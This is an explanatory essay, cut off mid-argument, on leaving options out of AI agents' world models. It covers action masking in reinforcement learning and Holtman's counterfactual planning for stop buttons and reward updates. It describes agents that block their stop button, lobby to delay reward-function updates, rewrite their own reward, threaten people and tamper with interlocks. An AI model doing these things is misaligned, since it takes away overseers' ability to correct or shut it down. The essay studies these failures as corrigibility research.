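# When an agent's world model leaves out options, is the agent safer or more brittle?

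## What it means to leave an option out of an agent's model

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Chess programs, robot vacuum cleaners and language models that book flights are all agents. Engineers who want to keep an agent from doing harm can train it to behave well, or watch it and step in. They can also leave the dangerous option out, so that the agent picks from a list without that action, plans on a map with a room missing, or works from a description of its situation that omits some fact. This approach is appealing because an agent cannot choose what it has no way to represent. But the omission remains when the missing option is the right one, or when something happens for which the agent has no category.

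### The robot and its map

*Prototypical Applications*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a delivery robot that carries parcels, drinks and dishes between laboratories and offices. The robot can push doors but not pull them, and a stairway on its floor could damage it. Its knowledge comes partly from experience and partly from its designer, who may supply a map. The version used here adds a door at the end of the main corridor that opens onto a loading bay, where trucks reverse and the floor ends in a drop. The bay also leads to the other half of the building, so the robot could go that way if the corridor were closed.

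The robot needs a world model, meaning whatever an agent uses to predict what will happen, including what would follow from its own actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) reserves the term for representations that a system has learned, which would exclude a map drawn by hand. Who or what drew the map makes little difference to the question of omissions. Zhu also says that a model need only reproduce the properties of reality that serve its purpose, not every detail. Every model therefore leaves things out, and the interesting questions are which things it leaves out and whether anyone chose them.

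An agent's model can leave out an option even when nobody wrote the model down. Some agents have no explicit world model, only a policy, which is a rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into an action. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm that recovers an approximate predictive model from the policy alone, for agents that can reliably achieve a range of goals. The recovered model gets more accurate as the agent gets closer to optimal and as it handles longer sequences of goals. For agents that manage only one-step goals, the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

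An agent's action set is the list of actions it can choose from at a given moment. This set changes from place to place. For example, a robot cannot pick up an object that it is nowhere near, as the same textbook points out in *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*. The agent's ontology is broader and covers all the kinds of things, actions, places and events that its world model can represent. Poole and Mackworth (2009) stress that "the world does not determine what individuals there are", so whoever builds the model divides the world up to suit the task. If the robot's ontology includes corridors, rooms, doors, people and parcels but not trucks, the robot has to represent a truck as something else, probably an obstacle.

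Ontology restriction means deliberately leaving something out of an agent's ontology or action set to make the agent safer. This excludes accidental gaps, which are common. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) regard incompleteness as inevitable for any model of a complex real setting, whether handmade or learned.

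### Absent, forbidden and blocked

Suppose the building manager wants the robot to stay out of the loading bay. The manager could erase the door from the map, showing an unbroken wall in its place. The door is then absent, meaning that the model does not represent it and the action set does not include using it. The manager could instead leave the door on the map and tell the robot not to use it, which makes the door forbidden. Or the manager could lock the door, which makes it blocked, because the robot can try to use it but the environment stops the attempt.

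To someone standing in the corridor these arrangements look alike on most days. Inside the planner they are quite different. A simple planner goes through each action *a* in its action set, uses the world model to work out how likely each next state *s′* is from the present state *s*, and adds up the value *V* of those states weighted by their probabilities:

score(*a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · V(*s′*)

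The planner then takes the action with the highest score. Say the route through the bay is 40 metres and the corridor route is 90. If the door is forbidden, the planner can still give the bay route a good score. The instruction has to outweigh that score, and if the designer wrote it as a penalty, the penalty may be too small. If the door is locked but the model doesn't include the lock, the planner chooses the bay route. The robot drives to the door, pushes, and stays where it is. It may then push again or look for a key. The planner has no *a* to score only when the door is absent from the model. In that case the size of the saving, whether 50 metres or 500, can't affect its choice.

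Robot software already has settings close to absent, blocked and forbidden. Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones*, part of the documentation for an open-source navigation package, explains how an operator can paint no-go areas onto a map image. If the zone is in the global map, which the software uses to plan whole routes, the planned routes go round it. If the zone is only in the local map, the robot will not enter it, but its planned path may still run straight through. An operator can also paint an area in an intermediate shade, which lets the robot cross it with a penalty. The match with the three categories is loose, since a keepout zone still shows up as occupied cells, rather like a wall, but a zone in the global map does take the route out of planning.

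Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its documentation for the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on its language models. A developer can deny calls to a tool or hide the tool from the model entirely. Anthropic also warns that a rule against writing to a directory stops the model's file tools and common shell commands, but a script that the model runs can still write there. Similarly, when an action is removed from a robot's action set, some combination of the remaining actions may still have the same effect. If the robot loses "open the loading-bay door" but keeps "drive forward", and it can open doors by driving into them, it can still end up in the bay without having planned to.

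An agent may also discover an option that its model left out. Planning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the decision maker is assumed to know all the states and actions. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops that assumption. Its decision maker can perform only the actions it is aware of. If it doesn't suspect that any are missing, the missing actions play no part in its decisions. If it realises that there may be more, it gets an extra action, "explore", which has some probability of finding a new one. When that probability is too low, the decision maker never learns to act near-optimally. When it is somewhat higher, learning may take exponential time, and when it is high enough, polynomial time is sufficient. The paper treats discovery as progress, but for a designer who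 deliberately left a door out of a robot's model, discovery is a risk, because a robot that tests walls for new exits has a fair chance of finding the door.

### What can be missing

An agent's model may leave out one of the agent's own actions. Saisubramanian and colleagues retell a case from Boston, where seagulls standing in the street brought self-driving cars to a halt. The cars were programmed not to hit obstacles, but they had no option to edge forward and startle the birds. Engineers added that option later. As far as the account goes, it was missing because nobody had thought a car would need it, not because someone had removed it for safety.

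The model may instead leave out a region, such as the loading bay. This causes a problem if someone wheels the robot into the bay to get it out of the way, because the robot is then in a place its map treats as impassable. Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* lists a setting for this case, off by default, that replaces the ban with a very high cost while the robot is inside the zone. The robot can then plan a way out, and the high cost favors leaving quickly.

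A model can also leave out what other people or objects can do. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, give the example of a game in which player A can stop at once, which pays both players 1, or pass the move to B. One of B's two moves leaves A with 0, and the other makes passing worthwhile for A. In one equilibrium, A passes and B makes the second move. But if A is unaware of that move, A expects to get 0 from passing and so stops. A reasons correctly from what it knows, but "cannot even contemplate this possibility", as Halpern and Rêgo put it. As a partial remedy, they suggest that a player who suspects the opponent has some unknown move can add a "virtual" move to the game tree as a placeholder, with a guess at what it would lead to. A robot has A's problem if its map shows a wall where the loading-bay door is and a driver opens that door from outside.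 It could use a placeholder for "something may come through here".

Last, the model may lack a fact about the agent's own situation. Suppose the maintenance team has left a master key card in the robot's frame, and the robot's model does not include it. If the robot knew about the card, it could deliver to locked offices, but it could also enter rooms it should stay out of. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) examines the same tension with facts about patients. A risky treatment helps 40% of a population, and each patient treated counts +1 if they needed the treatment and −1 if they did not. Without further information, it is best to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0. Now suppose the designer gives an AI system an attribute that separates the 40% from the other 60%. An AI that shares the designer's aims might treat only the patients who need it, for an average payoff of 0.4. One with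 opposite aims might treat only the other 60%, for an average of −0.6. As a compromise, the paper suggests revealing only attributes that pick out small groups, which limits how many patients the AI can help or harm.

Any of these gaps can lead to an out-of-model event, meaning one that fits none of the categories in the agent's model. Dietterich's *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) separates "known unknowns", which a computer can reason about explicitly, from "unknown unknowns", which its models do not capture. A corridor that may be closed is a known unknown if the robot's map allows for closures, but a truck is an unknown unknown for this robot. Learning from more data helps only so far because, as the Shanghai team notes, safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in the training data. The agent therefore needs a fallback for when no listed option fits,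 such as stopping, asking a person or handing over control.

### When leaving the door out pays

In an invented example, the robot misuses the door on 2% of days when the door is available, and each misuse, such as crushing a parcel or making a truck driver brake, does 100 units of harm. When the door is absent, the robot can't misuse it, but on 0.5% of days something closes the corridor while the robot is on the wrong side. The robot is then stuck with a load of laboratory samples, which does 500 units of harm.

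| Design | Days with trouble | Cost each time | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door available | 1 in 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Door absent, no fallback | 1 in 200 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Door absent, with fallback | 1 in 200 | 50 | 0.25 |

So erasing the door from the robot's model makes things slightly worse, even though the robot gets stuck only a quarter as often as it used to misuse the door. The break-even rate *q* of closures solves *q* × 500 = 2, which gives 0.004, or 1 day in 250. If the corridor closes less often than that, erasing the door is better. In the last row, the stuck robot stops and sends a message, and someone fetches the samples. This fallback cuts the cost of being stuck to 50 and the daily cost to 0.25, an eighth of the daily cost with the door. The break-even rate rises to 1 day in 25.

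Leaving out an option is generally worthwhile when *pH* > *qC*, where *p* is the chance of misuse, *H* is the harm from misuse, *q* is the chance that the option will be needed, and *C* is the harm from lacking it when needed.

This rests on several assumptions, and the biggest is that the designer knows *q*. Suppose the designer has a full year of records, covering 250 working days. If the true rate is 1 in 200, there is a 29% chance that the records show no closures. If it is 1 in 250, the chance is 37%. The designer therefore cannot tell from a year of records whether the building's closure rate is above or below break-even. This matters much less with the fallback in place, because a rate of 1 in 25 would produce about ten closures a year, which the designer would notice. The problem is worse for an out-of-model event, because the designer has not thought of the event and so cannot estimate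 its rate.

The calculation makes other assumptions, which are hard to check. It assumes that the door is useful only on closure days, that it always gets the robot out on those days, and that erasing it from the robot's model does not lead the robot to misuse something else. It also assumes that the fallback always works, meaning that the robot notices it is stuck and a person answers. Finally, it uses only averages, so a building that could not survive one loss of 500 would need a different calculation.

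Economists have studied much the same trade-off in delegation between people. Kleiner traces this literature to Holmström's work in 1977. A principal, such as a firm, gives a better-informed but biased agent some discretion to use what the agent knows, and restricts the permitted actions to counter the bias. In *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), the principal commits to a set of decisions and the agent picks its favourite. If the two parties' preferences are close enough, the best set is an interval, as when a manager may spend any sum up to a ceiling. Most of this literature, by Kleiner's account, places both the action and the state of the world on a single line. Nothing can happen off that line, so this work does not cover out-of-model events.

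In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) extend the problem to AI and add what they call reach, the acts available to an agent. They prove that willingness to hand over every decision requires near-perfect agreement in values, while handing over decisions in one particular context can be rational with much less agreement. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values and open boxes with uncertain payoffs. Alice can reach three boxes and Bob five, and Bob scores −1.57 to Alice's −0.11, where lower is better. Bob's two extra boxes hold only gains, so his better score doesn't show that leaving options in helps in general. Herrmann and colleagues grant that reach can also make things much worse. The effect depends on what the extra options lead to and how often each outcome occurs in the agent's environment.

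Real systems rarely come with *p*, *H*, *q* and *C* specified, so each case needs plainer questions. What was missing from the agent's model or its action set? Who decided to leave it out, if anyone did? What benefit did the omission bring? What did the agent do in situations its model didn't cover?

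## Action masks in reinforcement learning

The most direct way to leave out an option is to remove it from the list of actions just before the agent chooses. The filter that does this is called an action mask, and engineers use it mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because the algorithm multiplies them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The agent has to try actions to learn which are good, including useless and harmful ones.

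### From scores to a masked choice

Suppose the delivery robot is at the end of the main corridor, with the loading-bay door straight ahead. Its policy is a neural network that gives each of four actions a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.4 for forward, 0.3 for left, 0.2 for right and 0.1 for back. The mask then works in four steps.

1. A separate program checks the current state and lists the permitted actions, which here are left, right and back.
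2. It sets the probability of "forward" to zero.
3. The other three probabilities add up to 0.6, so it divides each of them by 0.6. Left becomes 0.5, right 0.33 and back 0.17.
4. The agent draws one action at random using the new probabilities.

In symbols, if φ(*s*, *a*) is 1 when action *a* is permitted in state *s* and 0 when it is not, the masked policy is

π_masked(*a* | *s*) = φ(*s*, *a*) · π(*a* | *s*) / Σ π(*a′* | *s*)

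where the sum runs over the permitted actions. Left is still three times as likely as back, as it was before.

Masking also changes what the agent learns. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four equally likely actions. Masking the third changes the probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. The agent picks the first action and gets a reward of 1. Without the mask, the training signal for the network's scores would be +0.75 for the first action and −0.25 for each of the others. With the mask, it is +0.67 for the first, −0.33 for the two other permitted actions, and 0 for the masked one. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is still a correct learning signal for the masked policy. But because the signal for a masked action is zero, the robot's experience at the loading-bay door never teaches it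 that driving forward there is a bad idea. The network still has a score for that action, and the score may be high.

### Replacing or projecting an unsafe action

A designer can also let the agent propose anything and correct the proposal afterwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares masking with two such methods. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be drawn at random or supplied by a backup controller. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.

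Suppose a robot can steer anywhere from −1 to 1, only −0.5 to 0.5 is currently safe, and the agent proposes 0.9. Random replacement could give any value in the safe range, such as −0.3. Projection gives 0.5. Masking is harder to define for a continuous range of actions. Krasowski and colleagues scale the full range down to the safe one, so 0.9 becomes 0.45. Under replacement and projection, the unsafe action stays in the agent's action set and something outside the agent stops it, so the action is closer to blocked than to absent.

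The researchers tested all three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane while random pushes disturb it. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times from different random starting points. The methods differed more clearly on the drone task. The table gives average results from 30 test flights after training, for three of the algorithm set-ups. Rewards closer to zero are better.

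| Learning algorithm | No safety layer: reward | No safety layer: violation rate | Random replacement: reward | Projection: reward | Masking: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

All three safety methods had a violation rate of zero throughout. For the first two algorithms, they also greatly improved the reward, so there was no trade-off between safety and performance. In the last row, the unprotected agent also committed no violations in the test flights, and it scored better than the masked one. In that case the mask improved safety only during training, when the unprotected agents did break the limits.

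Replacement did best on average across the five algorithms, and better still when the agent also received a small penalty each time the safety layer stepped in. Projection repeatedly pushes the agent to the edge of the safe set, which can leave few safe actions at the next step, and small rounding errors sometimes made the search for the nearest safe action fail.

Krasowski and colleagues found that the protected agents earned more reward at the start of training and then converged at least as fast as the unprotected ones. A smaller action set leaves less to explore. But they also note that an agent that tries unsafe actions may learn more about how its environment behaves.

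The continuous mask in these older results could only represent a safe set as a box centred in the full action range, so it excluded safe actions whenever the real safe set had another shape. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) removed much of that restriction by allowing convex sets, such as a hexagon. On four control tasks, its three new masks all led to higher final rewards and faster learning than no mask.

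### The model behind the mask

The zero violations follow from a proof that depends on a model. Krasowski and colleagues describe a scheme in which an action counts as verified only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one further verified action. An agent that starts in such a state therefore always has a verified action available, and by induction it stays safe until the end of the episode.

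The safety proof requires a verified safe starting point and sensors that report the state within known error limits. Most importantly, the model that computes the mask must cover everything relevant to safety and overestimate the uncertainty. In the drone task, the random pushes stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 in each direction, and the safety model allowed for that range. The proof does not apply to a push of 0.3, because the model does not include it.

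Masking moves the problem of gaps in a world model from the agent's model to the mask's. If the delivery robot's mask comes from a map with no trucks on it, the mask will permit a route under a reversing truck. A designer can guard against this by making the mask's model more pessimistic, but too much pessimism leaves only trivial actions. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever. They also point out that designers often weaken the definition of safety so that an unavoidable collision caused by someone else doesn't count as a violation.

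A partial remedy is to check the model while the agent runs. Krasowski and colleagues describe work from 2018 and 2019 by Fulton and Platzer, who paired the mask with a monitor that compares what just happened with what the model allowed. The later version uses several candidate models, and its guarantee holds as long as at least one of them is correct at all times. This helps when the designer is unsure which model is right, but it gives no guarantee if all of them leave out the truck.

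### When fewer actions help an agent plan

A smaller action set can be useful even when none of the actions is dangerous. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) builds a theory of this around affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that an environment makes possible for a particular creature. In the theory, each action has an intent, which is a description of the outcome it should produce in each state. An action counts as an affordance in a state if its real outcome matches the intent to within an error ε, where 0 requires a perfect match and 1 allows any mismatch. In a grid of rooms, "move left" is an affordance everywhere except where there is a wall immediately to the left. The agent learns a model of only the state–action pairs that are affordances, and plans as if all others were impossible.

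Their main theorem limits how much this can cost. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ [2*R* / (1 − γ)²] × [2γε + √( ln(2·|AF|·|Π| / δ) / 2*n* )]

The loss is the largest gap, across all states, between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the policy the agent computes from its reduced model.

- *R* is the largest reward available in one step.
- γ is the discount factor. As γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)² goes from 100 to 10,000, so model errors matter far more for agents that look a long way ahead.
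- ε is the mismatch between what the actions do and what the intents describe.
- *n* is the amount of data behind the model.
- |AF| is the number of affordable state–action pairs.
- |Π| is the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal, which grows quickly with the number of actions per state.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails.

The square root explains why fewer actions help when data are scarce. With little data, an agent that has many policies to choose from is likely to find one that looks good only because of errors in its model. In an invented environment with 100 states and δ = 0.05, four actions per state give 400 state-action pairs and up to 4¹⁰⁰ policies, while two actions give 200 pairs and up to 2¹⁰⁰ policies. At *n* = 1,000, cutting the actions from four to two lowers the square root from 0.27 to 0.20. At *n* = 100,000 it lowers it from 0.027 to 0.020, a reduction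 one-tenth as large.

The bound is also loose. With *R* = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0 and *n* = 1,000, it allows a loss of about 54 for the larger set and 40 for the smaller one, although no agent in this environment could lose more than 10. It indicates the direction of the effect, but a designer couldn't use it to choose the size of an action set.

Khetarpal and colleagues treat an overly small action set as a source of approximation error, which would raise ε, but the formula has no separate term for a missing action that the agent needs. Suppose ε covers only the actions that remain, and these behave exactly as intended. Then ε is 0, and with enough data the right-hand side shrinks towards 0, even if the missing action was the only way to reach the goal. The bound is therefore informative only about action sets that still contain a good route to the goal.

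In their experiment, an agent had to get from the bottom left to the top right of a grid world where moves sometimes failed. When the set included every state–action pair, planning came close to optimal at every failure rate. As the researchers tightened the standard for inclusion, the set shrank and planning fell further short of optimal, though unevenly, because the descriptions of the remaining actions became more accurate at the same time. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, extends the theory to actions that last many steps, such as driving a taxi to a passenger.

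### Training with a mask and then taking it away

Many masks remove only actions that would achieve nothing. Dropping an impossible move loses nothing if the mask is right, so leaving it out easily meets the break-even condition. The benefits can be large. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, on square maps from 4 to 24 tiles wide. An agent had to select the unit it was giving orders to, and usually only two choices were valid, so a random guess was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.3% on the largest. Masked agents reached a return of 40, which the researchers counted as solving the task, on every map. Unmasked agents were trained with penalties of 0 to 1 point for invalid actions, and none averaged a return above 1 on the three larger maps.

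Huang and Ontañón then removed the mask from trained agents. The agents' return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map, and to 25.9, 17.3 and 17.4 on the larger maps, in order of size. On the two largest maps, the agents selected an invalid unit 150 times or more in a game of at most 200 steps. The researchers correctly stress that they still did something useful, but on those two maps the agents lost more than half their return.

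*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann et al., 2026) reports much worse results than the 2020 study for masked agents whose masks are removed. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the best masked agent scored 45.6 with its mask and −0.9 without it. In a much simpler game about getting through a corridor with doors, masked agents scored 0.9 to 1.0 with their masks and 0.1 to 0.3 without them. The difference from the 2020 result may be partly due to the consequences of invalid actions. In the 2020 harvesting game, an invalid order had no effect, while the 2026 paper also classes actions with catastrophic outcomes, such as walking into lava, as invalid.

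To find the cause, researchers examined the network's internal activity. In masked agents, activity in states where an action was valid closely resembled activity in states where it was invalid, with a correlation of about 0.8 or more. Because the mask had always ruled out invalid actions, training never gave the network a reason to distinguish the two kinds of state.

Training without a mask has a different problem, which Zabounidis and colleagues call valid action suppression. Suppose a dungeon has a single staircase at the end of a long corridor. "Descend" does nothing in the corridor, so training keeps lowering its score there. The network uses the same parameters for all states, so the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent hasn't reached yet. They prove that the probability of the action at its first valid state is at most e^(−*K*)/*m*, where *m* is the number of actions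 and *K* is the suppression that has built up over training. The bound assumes that the invalid action is always worse than some valid one and that the network's representations of the corridor and the staircase overlap.

In Craftax, agents trained without a mask started with a 1 in 43 (about 0.023) probability of descending when standing on a staircase. That probability fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. The agents then recovered, and the best unmasked design finished at 43.9, close to the masked design's 45.6, so in this game the lack of a mask mostly delayed learning.

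The paper's remedy is to keep the mask during training and also teach the network to predict which actions the mask permits. An agent trained this way scored 43.2 when it filtered its actions by its own predictions instead of the true mask. With the true mask it scored 48.8, better than the agent trained with the mask alone. If a designer masks an action for safety, this training helps the agent cope much better when the mask disappears, but only because the agent now represents the option the designer wanted to leave out. The method also needs correct validity labels during training, which a game's rules can supply but which may not be available in a loading bay.

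### Letting an AI narrow people's choices

Masks can also restrict people. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, recruited 1,600 people to play 16,000 rounds of a firefighting game. Each round showed a forest of 100 tiles, some burning. At every step the player chose one burning tile to put out, while fire spread at random from the others. An AI agent rated the burning tiles, and the game greyed out those with low ratings. Players could not choose the greyed-out tiles, whereas they could have ignored ordinary advice.

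A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how much choice the player had. The AI rated each tile from 0 to 1, and a tile stayed available if its rating, plus a small random boost, was within that setting of the best tile's rating. At 0, the player had little choice beyond the AI's top-rated tile, while at 1 the player could choose any burning tile. The researchers tried settings across the whole range and got the best results at around 0.1.

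At the best setting, players earned a reward 29.65% higher than people playing with no restriction. The reward counts tiles that catch fire as losses, so these players lost roughly 30% fewer tiles. They also beat the AI playing alone by 2.31%, even though the AI was much better than unaided people. The AI's filter removed most of the poor moves, and the players' judgement added a little to what the AI could do alone.

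The filter's setting matters as much as the filter itself. If it is too strict, the player loses tiles that the AI has underrated, and if it is too loose, the player can make poor moves again. Straitouri and colleagues could find the right balance because they could run thousands of rounds and count the burnt tiles. However, the fires all followed the same rules, and the study covers only this one game, which the researchers call a toy. A setting tuned on these fires might remove the tile a player needs when a fire behaves in a new way.

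## A planner whose model contains no off switch

An action mask removes something an agent can do, but a designer can also omit from the agent's world model something people can do to it, such as switching it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off.

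Suppose the delivery robot can make ten more deliveries today, each worth 1 point, and the building manager will press its stop button after the fourth. In the time one delivery takes, the robot could push a trolley in front of the button, which would stop the manager from reaching it for the rest of the day. With an accurate world model, the robot's planner scores leaving the button alone at 4 and blocking it at 9. If the model leaves out what the button does, leaving it alone scores 10 and blocking it still scores 9, so the robot ignores the button and the manager can press it.

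It is hard to reward an agent for accepting shutdown without creating bad incentives. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is too low, the agent gains by resisting, and if it is too high, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing harm. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) considers an AI system whose keeper holds a detonator, and what would follow if the system were indifferent to being detonated and so had nothing to gain by interfering. Koen Holtman's counterfactual planning achieves this indifference by giving the planner a deliberately false model.

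### The learning world and the planning world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) presents a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving. The design uses two diagrams. The first shows the learning world, where the agent acts and collects data. For a deployed robot, this is the real world. At each step the agent records the state it was in, the action it took and the state that followed. A learning system uses these records to produce a function *L* that predicts how likely each next state is. The learning system works well when *L* ≈ *S*, where *S* is how the environment really behaves.

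The second diagram shows the planning world, a model that the agent builds inside its computer at every step. It starts from the present state *s* and takes its predictions from *L* and its scores from a reward function. The agent looks for the policy π* with the highest expected total

U = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

where R₀ is the reward for the first step and γ is the discount factor. It then performs, in the real world, the action that π* picks for state *s*.

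Unlike an ordinary planner, which makes its planning world as accurate as *L* allows, a counterfactual planner makes it wrong in some chosen respect. Holtman's simplest example is a planning world that ends after *N* steps, although the real agent keeps running. If *N* is 10, the agent never works toward anything that would benefit it only at step 11 or later, so its overseers have fewer long-term schemes to look for.

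### A button that does nothing in the plan

Holtman's safety-interlock agent has two modes. In "go" mode it follows π*, and in "stop" mode it does nothing. It switches permanently to "stop" in any of three cases:

- someone presses the stop button;
- the agent has run for more than a set number of steps, which covers the case where its overseers can no longer act;
- U rises above a set limit, which may mean that the agent has suddenly gained a lot of power.

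The planning world contains none of these rules. The button can still appear as an object, and simulated people can press it, but the simulated agent keeps working. The agent therefore gains nothing directly by protecting itself from the button.

Experience with the button doesn't lead the agent to correct its model, because *L* predicts only how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and the interlock is part of the program that chooses those actions. After a press, the program outputs "do nothing", and *L* correctly predicts what happens when the agent does nothing. Halpern and colleagues' decision maker, by contrast, could discover missing actions through experience. Holtman accepts that a learning system could also work out how its own program behaves, but the design never uses that knowledge to build the planning world, so its safety doesn't depend on keeping the button secret.

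### Ten paperclips or a new reward

People are unlikely to write a good reward function on the first attempt, so Holtman's next agent has an input terminal through which they can upload a better one. The terminal also gives the agent a new way to raise its score, by uploading a function of its own.

In Holtman's example, the current function gives 1 point per new paperclip. The agent can either make 10 paperclips and leave the terminal alone, or make none and upload a function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points per step whatever happens. The table shows both actions over two steps, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 and 10 paperclips in the second step.

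| Which function scores the second step | Make paperclips first | Rewrite the reward first |
|---|---|---|
| The one in the terminal at that time | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 0 + 0.9 × 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| The one in the terminal at the start | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The ordinary planner in the first row rewrites its reward. It would do this even if it had to fight people for the terminal and had only a 1% chance of winning, because 1% of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is still enormous. The counterfactual planner in the second row makes paperclips.

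In the diagram, I₀, I₁, I₂ and so on are the terminal's signals at successive steps, and an arrow from one item to another means that the first influences the second. In the ordinary planning world, each signal has an arrow to the reward for its own step. Holtman makes all these arrows start from I₀ instead, and deletes the arrows from the signals to the simulated agent's actions. The agent can still change I₁, but no reward depends on it.

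Holtman defines indifference in the same terms. An agent is indifferent to an item in its planning world if fixing that item at any value leaves U unchanged. This holds whenever no chain of arrows runs from an action, through the item, to a reward.

The real agent still accepts updates. When someone uploads a new function, it becomes I₀ in the next planning world, and the agent plans as if that function will last forever.

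### Tests in a simulated car factory

The evidence for this design consists of proofs and small simulations, not experience with real machines. The 2021 paper includes no simulations of its own and relies on *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), which describes an agent that behaves identically through a different mechanism. When that agent's reward function is updated, it receives a reward adjustment equal to the value it expected under the old function minus the value it expects under the new one. Holtman proves that the agent always takes the action that would be best if its current reward function never changed.

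The simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and has perfect knowledge of its toy world. Petrol cars earn 2 points and electric cars earn 1. After the sixth step, people upload a new reward function that gives −2 for a petrol car. At each step, the agent can build 10 cars, or build 9 petrol cars and use the spare resources to lobby for a delay to the update. The counterfactual planner never lobbied. An ordinary planner lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and when lobbying was most effective, it put off the update indefinitely.

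The omission also led the agent to waste production time. In one version, the agent could pause production to install equipment that raised its output of petrol cars from 10 to 16 per step. When it got this chance at the sixth step, it installed the equipment just before the update and never used it, even though it had an exact forecast of the update. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an agency that keeps approving grants under a failing policy until the day the policy changes.

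In another version, the electric-car equipment would break at step 10 unless the agent did maintenance at step 3. The counterfactual planner skipped the maintenance, built electric cars for three steps after the update, and then stood idle. Holtman fixed this with a penalty of 10,000 points for losing the ability to build electric cars. The fix works only for abilities the designer thinks to list. This penalty would not have preserved the factory's ability to make paperclips if people later wanted them.

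The strangest result came from a factory whose owners would wreck the petrol equipment if they thought the system was faulty. They would conclude this if petrol cars kept coming for three more steps after they uploaded the new function. The real terminal worked, so they had no reason to attack. In the agent's simulated future, however, uploads have no effect on the agent, so the owners did attack. The agent could postpone the attack by postponing the upload. At middling levels of lobbying power, it lobbied in the real factory to do so, guarding against a threat that existed only because of the gap in its model. This effect disappeared at higher levels.

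### How the interlocks can fail

Holtman acknowledges that the agent may still have an indirect reason to disable its button. Suppose a paperclip-making agent considers threatening people until they help. The simulated people react as real people would, and they are more likely to give in if they can't reach the stop button. Blocking the button then becomes part of the best plan, even though the button does nothing in that plan. If the overseers can always reach the button before the agent blocks it, the attempt should be pointless in the agent's model. If the plan looks very profitable, U may exceed its limit and stop the agent. Holtman concedes that the agent is unsafe if neither safeguard works.

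Even though the agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, it may still damage the terminal to make paperclips from its metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent nearby scrap that is easier to obtain.

A third problem is that *L* may be wrong, so an action that looks harmless in the plan could break an interlock in reality. The planning world then has an accidental gap as well as the deliberate one. Finally, an action the agent tries at random while learning could hit the button's wiring.

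Holtman proposes further protection around the agent's computer. The designer caps the reward, so that tampering can gain at most some amount *B*, and installs alarms that trigger a penalty of 200*B*. Even if the agent has a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms, the expected penalty is 2*B*, which is more than it could gain by tampering. This depends on *L* predicting the alarms correctly. Holtman doesn't claim that any of these measures eliminates the risk, and recommends using several independent ones.

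### Who keeps the switch working?

An agent that ignores its switch also has no reason to maintain it. Soares and colleagues proved a version of this objection for an agent that receives compensating utility when someone presses its stop button. In their example, the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and can make the machines obey the button with a little extra effort.

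Say that the project is worth 100 if the machines ignore the button and 99.9 if they obey it. If someone presses the button, machines that keep running do 1,000 units of damage, and machines that stop do none. The payment is the value the agent would have had without a press, minus the value it gets with one:

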